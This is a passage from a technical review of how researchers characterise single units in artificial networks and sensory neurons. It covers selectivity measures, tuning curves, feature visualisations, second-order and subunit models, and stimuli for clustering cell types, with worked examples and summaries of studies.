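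Slapik trained versions of LeNet, a small convolutional classifier, on colour CIFAR-10, with ten networks at each depth from two to five layers. Their first layer had six filters of five by five pixels, each followed by a rectifier. Slapik measured selectivity in two ways. The first was kurtosis, the average fourth power of a response's distance from its mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is high when a unit responds weakly to most images but very strongly to a few. The second compared a unit's average response to its preferred category with its average response to the other categories.

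First-layer units in the two-layer networks had higher kurtosis than those in deeper networks. They were also more selective for one category, although the difference between two and three layers was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A linear classifier identified the category more accurately from the first layer of the two-layer networks, while a nonlinear classifier, which compared each image with its ten nearest neighbours, was more accurate with the first layer of the deeper networks.

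These results resemble those of Lindsey and colleagues, who measured second-layer units, which combine inputs that have already passed through rectifiers. But Slapik measured the first layer, where every unit is a linear-nonlinear unit, so no interaction between filters can explain the increase in selectivity.

The explanation must be in the filters and biases. A filter that matches a rare pattern will respond strongly to few images, and a higher threshold can have a similar effect even if the filter stays the same. If $a$ is standard Gaussian, the kurtosis of $\max(0, a)$ is 5.4, while that of $\max(0, a-1)$ is about 23. Comparing only the filters would miss this difference, but adding each unit's bias, a single number, would be enough to predict its response to any image.

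## What responses to stimuli reveal and what they miss

One filter and a bias usually can't describe a unit deeper in a network than Slapik's, so researchers often record the unit's responses to images instead. They can plot a tuning curve, collect the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, or search for an artificial image that activates it even more strongly.

A small example shows what these descriptions can add to a filter:

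$$E = 2 + \max(0, a) - \max(0, b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly an image contains two unrelated patterns, such as a curved outline and a fine texture. A negative value means the pattern appears with light and dark swapped. The unit's baseline response is 2. The outline raises the response, the texture lowers it, and the swapped versions have no effect. If $a$ and $b$ are independent standard Gaussian variables, the best linear fit is $2 + 0.5a - 0.5b$. The table compares the unit's response with this fit for inputs of equal strength.

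| Input $(a, b)$ | What the image contains | Unit E | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Outline | 3 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | Texture | 1 | 1.5 |
| (−1, 0) | Swapped outline | 2 | 1.5 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | The fitted filter | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | The fitted filter, swapped | 1.29 | 1.29 |

The linear fit exactly predicts the unit's response to an image of the filter itself, but it is wrong about which image produces the strongest response. It predicts a blend of the outline and the swapped texture, but the unit responds more strongly to the outline alone.

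### Tuning curves, natural examples and optimised images

To measure a tuning curve, a researcher chooses stimuli that differ in only one property. The researcher shows the unit each stimulus, averages over repeats if the unit is noisy (as living cells are), and plots the responses alongside the baseline. This method requires no assumption about how the unit works.

The weakness of this method is that its results depend on the chosen family of stimuli. If every stimulus varies the outline and leaves out the texture, then $b = 0$ and the curve for unit E is $2 + \max(0, a)$. This curve never drops below the baseline, so it gives no sign that an image could suppress the unit. Covering more properties quickly increases the number of stimuli needed, since ten values for each of six properties already make a million.

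A large collection of photographs is varied enough that a researcher can study a unit without guessing which properties matter. The researcher runs all the photographs through the network, sorts them by the unit's response and looks at the top few. These can be hard to interpret because each photograph contains many things. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of dog eyes, which usually appear with dog faces. A page of dog photographs may therefore not show whether the unit responds to the eye or to the whole face.

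An optimised image can in principle separate the two, because the search has no reason to add a face if an eye is enough. It usually starts from random noise $x$ and repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla r(x)$$

where $r$ is the unit's response and $\eta$ is a small step size. After each step, the researcher may rescale the image to keep its contrast fixed. Most versions also penalise or filter out the fine noise that such searches tend to produce. The result is an estimate of the preferred stimulus, and in work on image networks it is often called a feature visualisation.

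The search uses the same derivative as a gradient map, but follows it through a series of images. For unit E, the gradient at an image that contains both patterns is (1, −1), the same direction as the fitted filter. The search gradually removes the texture. Once the texture is gone, removing more has no effect, and the search ends with only the outline. But if it starts from an image with a negative $a$, it can stop at the baseline, where the gradient is zero. This is one reason to repeat the search from several starting images.

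### Optimised images against filters in mice

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) tested whether an optimised image drives a living neuron better than the neuron's filter does. Searching for the optimised image requires derivatives, so they first built a model of each neuron. They showed 5,000 natural images to awake mice, recorded from thousands of neurons in V1, and trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. They also trained a linear-nonlinear version with the same architecture but no nonlinear steps in the shared layers.

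Overnight, the researchers used the network to find an optimised image for each of 150 neurons per mouse, and the linear-nonlinear model to find each neuron's filter. On later days, they showed both to the same neurons, with brightness and contrast matched. Of 750 neurons in five mice, 569 responded more strongly to the optimised image than to the filter. The difference was statistically significant for 228 of those, while 10 neurons responded significantly more strongly to the filter.

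For a linear-nonlinear unit with a rising curve, no image of the same contrast can produce a stronger response than the true filter. A filter estimated from natural images may be slightly wrong, though, so the optimised image could have produced a stronger response because it was closer to the true filter. To check this, Walker and colleagues used the optimised images as filters and found that they predicted the neurons' responses less well than the fitted filters did. This counts against that explanation, although filters fitted to predict responses have an advantage in such a comparison.

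In a check that bears more directly on linear summaries, they fitted a linear-nonlinear model to the convolutional network's own responses and obtained almost the same filters as they had from the mice. The filters alone would therefore not distinguish the network from the simpler model. But the network predicted responses to new images better, and the images found with it drove the neurons more strongly.

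The optimised images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, whereas many of the filters looked like Gabors. A Gabor, the standard description of a V1 filter, is a patch of stripes that fades toward its edges. In one mouse, Walker and colleagues used the network to search a fine grid of Gabors for the best one for each neuron. The optimised image drew a stronger response than the best Gabor from 131 of 150 neurons, and the difference was significant for 93 of them. Only 2 neurons responded significantly more strongly to the Gabor. A tuning curve made with Gabors, however finely sampled, would have missed the best stimuli for the neurons that responded more strongly to the optimised image.

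Natural examples came closer to matching the optimised images. The best patches from a new set of 5,000 photographs looked very similar to them, but 114 of the 150 neurons still responded more to the optimised image, 52 of them significantly. The network predicted that only 1.6 per cent of the patches would produce more than half of the response to the optimised image, and that only 0.04 per cent, or about two patches, would produce more than three-quarters. The strongest examples in a collection of this size may therefore fall well short of a neuron's maximum response.

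Walker and colleagues selected neurons that both models could predict reasonably well, which probably left out most complex cells, because a linear-nonlinear model predicts those poorly. This makes the advantage over filters more impressive, since a filter should work for the selected neurons. But it also limits the finding that searches from different starting images converged on similar results, which Walker and colleagues took as a sign that these neurons had few obvious invariances. Searches on complex cells, whose best image can have any phase, might well have produced dissimilar images.

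### Images that suppress a neuron

A search can also find the image that lowers a unit's response the most. For a linear unit at fixed contrast, this image is always the preferred stimulus with light and dark swapped, so finding it adds no information. For unit E, the search reveals the texture, which is unrelated to the outline.

Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, looked for such images in macaques. They recorded from neurons in V1 and V4, a later visual area that responds to more complex shapes, textures and colours. Like Walker and colleagues, they trained networks to predict each neuron's responses. They kept the neurons whose responses the networks predicted well (443 of 453 in V1 and 205 of 394 in V4). They then ran 1.2 million photographs through the networks to find the ones with the highest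 and lowest predicted responses for each neuron, and also generated images optimised to produce each extreme.

Suppression is visible only in neurons that fire at rest, so Karantzas and colleagues concentrated on neurons that gave graded responses to many images, which tended to have higher baseline firing rates. They selected these neurons by skewness, which measures how far a few very strong responses stretch the distribution to one side. They set the cut-off at 2, the skewness of an exponential distribution, although skewness varied across the neurons with no natural break.

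The least activating images of each of these neurons usually resembled one another. In V1 they differed from the most activating images in orientation, stripe width, phase or texture, and in V4 they showed different contours, colours and textures. Karantzas and colleagues measured the resemblance with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of similarity. They compared each neuron's ten most activating images, and its ten least activating images, with random ones. In V1, the most activating images were significantly more alike than random images for 293 of 315 neurons, and the least activating images were for 281. In V4, both sets were significantly more alike than random images for all 168 neurons.

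Simulated simple and complex cells did not reproduce this pattern. The least activating photographs for a simulated simple cell had the cell's preferred orientation but a different phase, as expected of a single filter. Those for a complex cell had nothing obvious in common. Many of the recorded neurons therefore seem to behave more like unit E, with one feature that excites them and another that suppresses them. Karantzas and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the two features, so knowing one would not help to guess the other.

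The evidence for suppression is less direct than the evidence for excitation in mice, because Karantzas and colleagues did not show their animals the extreme images they had picked from the 1.2 million. They checked the models on only 75 test images for V1 and 150 for V4, which the animals had seen many times. For neurons with graded responses, the test image with the lowest predicted response tended to produce firing below the baseline. Separately trained models also agreed about the extreme images, but they had learned from the same recordings and so could share some errors.

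Contrast could also explain some of the suppression, because two images with equal measured contrast can still differ in effective contrast for a nonlinear cell. Franke, Karantzas and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 version of their paper. In the earlier version (2025), they wrote that equalising contrast ensured that differences in response reflected features.

Karantzas and colleagues also tested how well the two extremes predict the responses in between. They scored about 200,000 images on their similarity to each neuron's most activating images and to its least activating ones, then used linear regression to predict the model's response from the two scores. In V4, the scores explained only 23 per cent of the variance on average for neurons with graded responses, though this fell to 4 per cent when random images replaced both extremes. Replacing only the least activating images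 also made the predictions worse, so those images add information that the most activating ones lack.

### Why the extremes do not determine the rest

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove that this is a general problem. They consider a function $f$ that gives each image a response between 0 and 1. Someone knows which images produce the highest and lowest responses, and the values of those responses, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The paper examines how well this person can predict the response to any other image.

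Guessing the midpoint every time gives an error of at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Geirhos and colleagues show that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a function's responses from its extremes can guarantee an error smaller than half the function's range. For any function and any method, there is another function with exactly the same extremes for which the method is wrong by at least that much on some image. This holds even if a person making the prediction knows that the function is monotonic, or that it consists of linear pieces, as a network of rectifiers does. For convex functions, the unavoidable error is at least a quarter of the range. In all these cases, the person can't even reliably tell whether a response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

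The problem can arise even for linear units. Take two pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the units $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Both units reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. But if only the first pixel is white, one unit responds at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. The units share the same extremes because each pixel has its own limit, so maximizing either unit makes every pixel with a positive weight fully white.

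If the search instead fixes the overall strength of the image, a linear unit's preferred stimulus is proportional to its weights and the ambiguity disappears. Nonlinear units can still differ in ways their preferred stimuli don't show. Units A and B from earlier have the same preferred stimulus at any fixed strength and respond to it equally, but only B responds to (1, −1).

These theorems concern what can be guaranteed, so they measure error at the worst image, and the second function may be one that no ordinary training run would produce. Geirhos and colleagues do cover networks that are optimal for some training set, but that set can contain any data. Experiments are needed to find out how often real units share a preferred stimulus but respond differently to other stimuli.

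They showed that it is at least easy to build such units. Let $f$ be the response of a unit that detects feathers and $d$ the response of one that detects doughnuts. Let $z$ be the output of a small classifier that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. For a large constant $k$, the new unit computes

$$\max(0,\ d - kz) + \max(0,\ f + kz - k)$$

For a photograph, $z = 1$, so the first term is zero and the unit responds to feathers. For a synthetic image, $z = 0$, so the second term is zero and the unit responds to doughnuts. A search that starts from noise activates only the doughnut detector, so it produces a picture of a doughnut.

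Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, giving each the visualisation of a different category. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Optimised images usually produce much larger responses than photographs, so the researchers could also manipulate visualisations without the classifier. In ResNet-50, they added units with thresholds too high for any photograph to reach. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualisation, and accuracy did not change.

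Someone inspecting a network that someone else trained might have to worry about this kind of manipulation. To test whether visualisations also mislead in ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues made optimised images for the last layer of an unaltered InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known category. They then compared how these images and photographs of the same category activated every earlier layer. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activity from optimised images was about as similar to the activity from photographs of their own category as the activity from photographs of unrelated categories was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

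Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. Their result is good evidence that natural and optimised images take different routes through the network, but their conclusion goes somewhat further. An optimised image could have unnatural colours and textures and still show correctly which shape the unit responds to. They accept such differences in early layers, but point out that the mismatch extends to layers that respond to parts of objects. They advise using visualisations to form hypotheses and testing them by other means.

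### Tests with people

A description could be useful even without any guarantee. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict the effect of covering part of an image. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a different area covered by a square of that area's average colour. One square reduced the unit's response as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants were given nine reference images showing what strongly activated the unit, and had to choose the copy that still activated it more.

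Participants were right 67 per cent of the time with optimised images as references (the paper's abstract gives 68). They also scored 67 per cent with the strongest natural examples, and between 66 and 67 with other kinds of reference. With no reference images, they still scored 60 per cent, compared with the 50 expected from guessing. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants.

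The references therefore helped, but optimised images had no clear advantage over photographs, although they are supposed to be good at isolating the cause of a response. Much of the score did not depend on knowing the unit, since always choosing the copy that showed more of the main object gave 63 per cent. The task may account for part of the difficulty, because a square of fixed size can't cover a feature precisely. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the unit.

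Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used an easier task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants saw two photographs, one that produced high activation in a unit and one that produced low activation, and had to say which was which. This time the reference images showed both extremes. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time when the reference images were natural, and optimised images were less helpful for every network tested. Larger and newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

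The 80 per cent figure comes from tests with the photographs that activated a unit most and least in the whole collection. Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used less extreme ones. People can thus recognise what produces a unit's strongest and weakest responses without being able to predict most of its behaviour.

### The rest of the activation range

Whether this matters depends on what the less extreme responses contribute to the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured that contribution in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They treated each channel of ResNet-50, averaged over positions, as one neuron. They set the neurons' activations to zero one neuron at a time and recorded how much the accuracy and loss changed for each of 50,000 images. For each neuron, they then sorted the images by its activation and added up the sizes of the changes, starting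 with the highest activation.

| Images, highest activations first | First layer | Last block of layers | Average over all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 15 images average nearly nine times the mean effect per image, but together they account for only about a quarter of one per cent of the total effect. Some methods describe a neuron from its 15 strongest examples, which leaves the other 99.7 per cent of the effect undescribed.

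Oikarinen and Weng silence neurons by setting their activations to zero, which may exaggerate the importance of ordinary images. If a neuron's activation is usually well above zero, this disturbs the network on almost every image, including those where the activation is typical. They also add up the changes regardless of direction, so small accidental changes on thousands of images count toward the total. Setting each neuron to its average activation would address the first problem. Even so, 15 or 100 top images could represent a neuron's whole effect only if they mattered far more than they appear to in these figures.

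A neuron's weaker activations can also mean something different from its strongest ones. One neuron in the last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but its weaker responses are mainly to dogs and similar animals, which a page of its top images would not show.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each neuron over its whole range with what they call a linear explanation:

$$r(x) \approx \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

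Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$, such as "ski" or "dog", is present in image $x$. The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. A regression then searches for at most ten concepts whose weighted sum best predicts the neuron's activations.

This kind of explanation is linear in concepts but not in pixels. A text-image model passes the pixels through many nonlinear layers to estimate the probability that an image shows a dog, so the explanation can describe behaviour that no linear filter on pixels could. For example, the concept "vertical stripes" covers stripes at every phase, and might be enough to describe a complex cell.

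Oikarinen and Weng tested the explanations by using them to predict activations for new images, with a different version of SigLIP detecting which concepts were present. For the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations. The best earlier method, which describes a neuron by one concept based on the 100 images that activate it most, had a correlation of 0.19.

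Another test measured how well the network still worked when the predicted activations were put back into it. Perfect predictions would score 1, and using the neuron's average activation for every image would score 0. Linear explanations scored 0.07, clearly better than the earlier method's 0.02, but they still miss most of what these neurons do.

Some of the shortfall may come from concepts that are missing from the list or that SigLIP scores inaccurately. Some could also come from the weighted sum, which leaves out interactions between concepts just as a sum over pixels leaves out interactions between pixels. Suppose a neuron's response is 1 for a dog in snow and 0 for everything else, and that dogs and snow each appear in half of the images, independently. The best linear explanation gives both concepts a weight of 0.5 and subtracts 0.25. It predicts 0.75 for a dog in snow and 0.25 for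 a dog on grass, while the actual responses are 1 and 0.

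## Methods that measure a unit's nonlinear behaviour

A weighted sum of concepts fails to explain the dog-in-snow unit because the unit responds to dog and snow together. Adding the product of the two concepts to the sum would make the explanation exact. Second-order methods do the same for pixels, giving a weight to every pair of inputs as well as to every single input. Other methods fit several filters at once, search for sets of images that produce similar responses in a unit, or read the product terms from the weights of a specially designed network.

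Units A and B from earlier, $\max(0, a+b)$ and $\max(0, a) + \max(0, b)$, are a useful test of these methods because on Gaussian inputs they have the same fitted filter, and the linear fit explains 73 per cent of the variance in both.

### Weights for pairs of inputs

To fit a quadratic, a researcher records the unit's responses to many inputs and looks for the constant $c$, filter $g$ and symmetric matrix $M$ that best predict them:

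$$r(x) \approx c + g \cdot x + \tfrac12\, x^\top M x$$

Each entry of $M$ belongs to a pair of inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs, applying Stein's lemma twice gives

$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,(x x^\top - I)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2 r(x)\big]$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Just as the fitted filter is the average gradient, $M$ is the average matrix of second derivatives.

The slope of A jumps from 0 to 1 where $a + b = 0$ and is constant everywhere else. Its average second derivative is therefore the probability density of $a + b$ at zero, which is $1/\sqrt{4\pi}$, or about 0.28. B has a separate jump for each input, where the density is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40, and it has no joint term:

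$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & 0.28 \\ 0.28 & 0.28 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.40 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are the directions it stretches without turning, and the eigenvalues are how much it stretches them. $M_A$ has an eigenvalue of 0.56 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), so A bends only along (1, 1). $M_B$ has an eigenvalue of 0.40 in both directions, which shows that B also depends on the difference between its inputs. Every linear summary missed this dependence.

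Adding the quadratic terms raises the explained variance from 73 to about 97 per cent for both units. The quality of the fit still doesn't distinguish them, so the researcher has to look at the matrix itself.

Spike-triggered covariance is a version of this method for living cells. The experimenter collects the stimuli that came just before each spike, calculates their covariance matrix and subtracts the covariance matrix of all the stimuli. The result shows the directions in which the stimuli before a spike vary more or less than usual. For an artificial unit with standard Gaussian inputs, weighted by the response as in the spike-triggered average $\mu$, the difference is

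$$\Delta C = \frac{M}{\mathbb{E}[r]} - \mu\mu^\top$$

| Change in variance | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Along (1, 1) | −0.57 | −0.29 |
| Along (1, −1) | 0 | +0.50 |

Both units respond mainly when the sum of the inputs is positive, so the inputs that drive them have a narrower range of sums. Only B also responds when the two inputs differ greatly, so the variance along (1, −1) rises by half for B.

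Second-order methods also detect gates. In the earlier example, $r = a\max(0, b)$, the input $b$ had a fitted weight of zero even though it controls whether the unit responds. The matrix $M$ reveals the interaction because its entry for the pair $(a, b)$ is 0.5.

Second-order methods fail when a unit's second derivatives average to zero. For example, the unit $r = abc$, with three independent zero-mean Gaussian inputs, has an average gradient of zero and an average second derivative of zero, so its filter and matrix contain only zeros. A third-order method would detect this unit, but the number of values to estimate rises quickly with the order. For 256 pixels, a filter has 256 weights and a symmetric matrix has 32,896 separate entries, while a recording of a cell may contain only a few thousand spikes.

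### Second-order structure in the auditory midbrain

In *Nonlinear response properties in the inferior colliculus*, Lyzwa, Chen and colleagues (2020) used spike-triggered covariance to study 178 neurons in the auditory midbrain of anaesthetised cats. White noise drives neurons in higher auditory areas poorly, so they used a ten-minute synthetic sound whose loudness and frequency content changed continually, and played it twice.

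For each of 220 frequency channels, they took the 50 milliseconds of sound before every spike, multiplied the loudness at each pair of time points and averaged the products over all spikes to get a matrix. The sound has short-term correlations, which would show up in this matrix. To remove them, they moved each spike by a random amount of up to 12.5 milliseconds, repeated the calculation and subtracted the result. They then split the remaining matrix into components and compared the size of each component with a noise level estimated from random one-minute pieces of the recording.

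In 102 neurons (57 per cent), at least one component exceeded the noise by three standard deviations. With a threshold of 1.6 standard deviations, the number rose to 132.

A neuron needed only one significant channel to count, which makes chance findings more likely. If the 220 channels were independent and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false positive, about a fifth of neurons with no second-order structure would still have at least one significant channel. However, chance would scatter these channels over the whole frequency range. Among the 132 neurons, 97 per cent had their strongest component within half an octave of the frequency they were most sensitive to, so most of the effect is probably real.

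It is less clear how many of these neurons need more than one filter, because Unit A would pass the same test. Its rectifier alone gives $M_A$ an eigenvalue of 0.56. Comparing the shapes of the second-order component and the spike-triggered average gives a better clue, since they would match for a linear-nonlinear unit. In 47 per cent of the neurons, the two peaked within 1.1 milliseconds of each other. In almost all the others, the second-order component peaked later, usually by 5 to 30 milliseconds, which a single filter would not explain. Lyzwa and colleagues suggest that matching shapes point to a nonlinearity in the neuron itself, while different shapes point to one already present in its inputs.

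They also distinguish components with the same pattern as the average from components with the opposite pattern. This distinction is doubtful, because a component $v$ and its negative $-v$ produce the same products. Analysing each channel separately also cannot detect a neuron that responds to a combination of two frequencies.

### Fitting several filters at once

A subunit model describes a unit as a small network. It applies several filters, passes each result through a curve, adds the outputs and applies a final curve:

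$$r(x) = G\Big(\sum_k c_k\, g(w_k \cdot x + b_k)\Big)$$

Here $w_k$ is the filter of subunit $k$, $b_k$ shifts its threshold, and $c_k$ is positive if the subunit excites the unit and negative if it inhibits it. If the curves are rectifiers, A needs one subunit, with the filter (1, 1), and B needs two, with the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1). This describes B more fully than the second-order matrix $M_B$, which has the same eigenvalue in every direction and so shows that two filters matter but not which two.

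In *Network Receptive Field Modeling Reveals Extensive Integration and Multi-feature Selectivity*, Harper, Schoppe and colleagues (2016) fitted such models to 76 neurons in ferret auditory cortex. The ferrets heard 20 five-second clips of natural sounds, including speech and ferret calls. The models predicted each neuron's firing from the previous 100 milliseconds of sound, divided into 34 frequency bands and 20 time steps. Every model started with 20 subunits, and a penalty on weight size shrank the weights that did not improve the predictions.

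On sounds not used for fitting, a purely linear model's predictions had an average noise-corrected correlation of 0.60 with the responses. Adding an output curve, which makes the model linear-nonlinear, raised this to 0.67, and adding subunits raised it to 0.73. The subunits improved the predictions for 70 of the 76 neurons and helped most with strong responses. The subunit model's squared error was 27 per cent lower than the linear-nonlinear model's during peaks in firing, and 8 per cent lower over the whole response.

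Most of the 20 subunits were unnecessary. Harper and colleagues counted a subunit as effective if it contributed at least 5 per cent of the total variance in the subunits' outputs. By this measure, 4 neurons had one effective subunit, 32 had two (always one excitatory and one inhibitory), and the rest had between three and seven. These numbers depend on the cut-off and the penalty, so they describe how complicated a neuron's response is rather than how many real input cells it has.

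On average, the models with subunits were also sensitive to a wider frequency range (0.83 octaves) and a longer time span (28 milliseconds) than the linear-nonlinear models, whose single filters covered 0.54 octaves and 14 milliseconds. A single filter may therefore give little or no weight to sounds that affect the neuron.

In many of the fitted models, several features had to occur together to produce a strong response. Harper and colleagues measured this in the 36 neurons with more than one excitatory subunit by leaving only one of those subunits active at a time and adding up the responses. For 24 of these neurons, the sum reached the level of a strong response less than half as often as the full model did.

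A unit can prefer combinations of inputs without having subunits. For example, the linear-nonlinear unit $\max(0, a+b-1)$ outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, but 0 when one is 1 and the other is 0. The better predictions are stronger evidence that one filter is not enough.

Subunit models can also fit the responses well with the wrong parts. Since $\max(0, a) = a + \max(0, -a)$, unit B is the same function as

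$$a + b + \max(0, -a) + \max(0, -b)$$

A model with one nearly linear subunit and two rectified ones could therefore reproduce B exactly, with filters quite different from (1, 0) and (0, 1). This could happen in practice, because many of the inhibitory subunits in the ferret models operated in the nearly linear part of their curves. The energy model has a similar ambiguity, since any rotation of its two filters as a pair gives the same response.

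### Many different images that excite one unit

A search for one preferred stimulus cannot show invariance, so Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, searched for a whole set of images at once. They looked for images that all activate a unit strongly but differ as much as possible from one another. The search maximises

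$$\sum_i r(x_i) + \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term rewards strong responses. In the second term, $P$ comes from a model of natural images and discourages unnatural noise. In the third, $d$ is the distance between two images, measured by how differently they activate the layer before the unit. All the images have the same fixed strength. Cadena and colleagues repeated the search with increasing values of $\lambda$ and kept the largest at which the average response stayed above a threshold, usually 90 per cent of the maximum.

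The formula uses the smallest distance because a poor set of images can still have a large average distance. Suppose six gratings that drive a complex cell are placed on a circle of radius 1 according to their phase. If three have one phase and three have the opposite phase, their average squared distance is the same as if all six were evenly spaced. But the smallest distance is 0 in the first arrangement and 1 in the second, so only the even arrangement scores well.

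Cadena and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated complex cell that responded at more than 80 per cent of its maximum to every phase. Because the cell slightly preferred one phase, four of six ordinary searches ended at the same image despite starting from different noise. Repeating an ordinary search works for a perfect energy model but fails for a slightly imperfect one. With the distance term, the six images spread evenly over all phases.

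In the image classifier VGG-19, they found two common kinds of invariance. Texture units responded to a pattern, such as a grid, wherever its lines fell. Shape units responded only when a feature, such as a circle, was in a particular place, but tolerated small changes in its form or colour. They measured invariance to position by generating a larger image in which every crop should activate the unit, then comparing the unit's responses to those crops and to the original set. Texture units responded almost as strongly to the crops, while shape units responded much less.

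Almost no units in the corresponding layers of ResNet-50 were texture units by this test, although the network performs the same task about as well. The set of images can therefore show a difference between networks that single preferred images would not.

The diversity of the images that strongly activate a unit has to be compared with a baseline, because even a linear unit responds strongly to somewhat varied images. For images of fixed strength, its response falls with the cosine of the angle between the image and the filter, so it stays above 90 per cent of its maximum for any image within about 26 degrees. Cadena and colleagues compared VGG-19 with a copy that had random weights. In one layer, all 256 trained units responded strongly to more varied images than the random units did, which suggests that training produced the invariance.

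The method cannot separate A from B at the usual threshold, which keeps only images above 90 per cent of the maximum response. At fixed strength, both units prefer (1, 1) and respond identically within 45 degrees of it, where neither input is negative. At 45 degrees the response has dropped to 71 per cent of the maximum, so the search would find the same images for both units. Spike-triggered covariance detects the difference because it also uses inputs that produce moderate or weak responses.

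Searching for a set of images can reveal invariances that no quadratic function would capture, because the search doesn't assume any particular form for the unit. When Cadena and colleagues applied this search to a network trained to predict responses in the primary visual cortex (V1) of monkeys, they found only the phase invariance of complex cells. They concluded that V1 cells probably have no other major invariances.

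### Half-fixed receptive fields in mice

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found another kind of invariance in V1, this time in mice. They showed 5,100 natural images to awake mice and trained networks to predict the responses, much as Walker, Sinz and colleagues had done to find single optimised images. For each neuron, they then generated 20 images that differed as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to at least 85 per cent of the maximum.

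For some neurons, all 20 images were nearly identical, as expected of a simple cell. A few neurons responded to gratings at different phases, as complex cells do. Many others had a receptive field divided into two parts, and responded to a fixed pattern in one part combined with any crop of a particular texture in the other. A single preferred image would show both patterns but not that the texture can shift.

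Ding and colleagues tested the varied images on the living neurons the next day. Over 500 neurons in eight mice, the images produced 75 per cent of the response to the best single image, while the models had predicted 85 per cent. The neurons are therefore probably less invariant than the models suggest. But controls that were at least as close to the best image in pixel values produced much weaker responses. Random changes to the best image produced 55 per cent of the response to the varied images, and similar natural photographs produced 63 per cent.

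They also tested the two-part description by building images directly from it. Images that combined the fixed pattern with random crops of the texture drove the neurons at 86 per cent of the level of the original sets, compared with 31 per cent for images made entirely from texture crops. Removing the fixed part of the best image reduced the response to 74 per cent, and removing the variable part reduced it to 33 per cent.

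This is strong evidence that the division is real, at least for the neurons tested. Ding and colleagues chose most of these neurons for their unusually diverse image sets, but they report similar results for a random selection of well-predicted neurons.

Natural photographs alone would rarely have been enough to find the pattern. Only 0.006 per cent of more than 41 million crops had a predicted response as strong as the generated images, and only 37 per cent of neurons had more than 20 such crops. Generating the images requires an accurate model of every neuron, which takes thousands of recorded responses to build, and a further recording session is needed to check the model's predictions. An artificial network can be searched directly, without a separate model, so the search needs only computing time.

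### Stimuli that tell groups of units apart

Someone who wants to sort units may not need a full description of each one. A few stimuli that produce different responses in different groups could be enough. Burg, Zenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Most discriminative stimuli for functional cell type clustering*, developed a procedure that finds the groups and the stimuli together:

1. Assign the units to groups at random.
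2. For each group, search for a stimulus that excites its members and leaves the other groups as quiet as possible.
3. Move each unit to the group whose stimulus excites it most.
4. Repeat the last two steps until no unit moves, then try splitting the groups and keep any split that improves the result.

For group $c$, the search maximises

$$J_c = \log \frac{\exp(\bar r_c(x)/\tau)}{\frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K \exp(\bar r_k(x)/\tau)}$$

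where $\bar r_k(x)$ is the average response of group $k$, $K$ is the number of groups, and $\tau$ controls how heavily responses in other groups count against a stimulus. If all the groups respond equally, $J_c$ is 0. If only group $c$ responds, it approaches $\log K$.

For living neurons, the procedure requires a predictive model of each cell. Cells respond to different parts of the screen, so two cells that work in the same way give different responses to the same image. The model lets researchers centre each stimulus on the part of the screen that a cell responds to. In later experiments, researchers can reuse the stimuli to sort new cells without training another model, which Burg and colleagues estimate is 20 per cent faster than traditional methods.

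They report that the procedure recovered functional groups in the retinas of mice and marmosets and in area V4 of macaques. The mouse data are the best test, because researchers have an established list of retinal cell types. That test used 2,448 cells of 17 types, which a classifier had assigned from other measurements. The classifier could make mistakes, so even correct groups would probably not match its labels perfectly.

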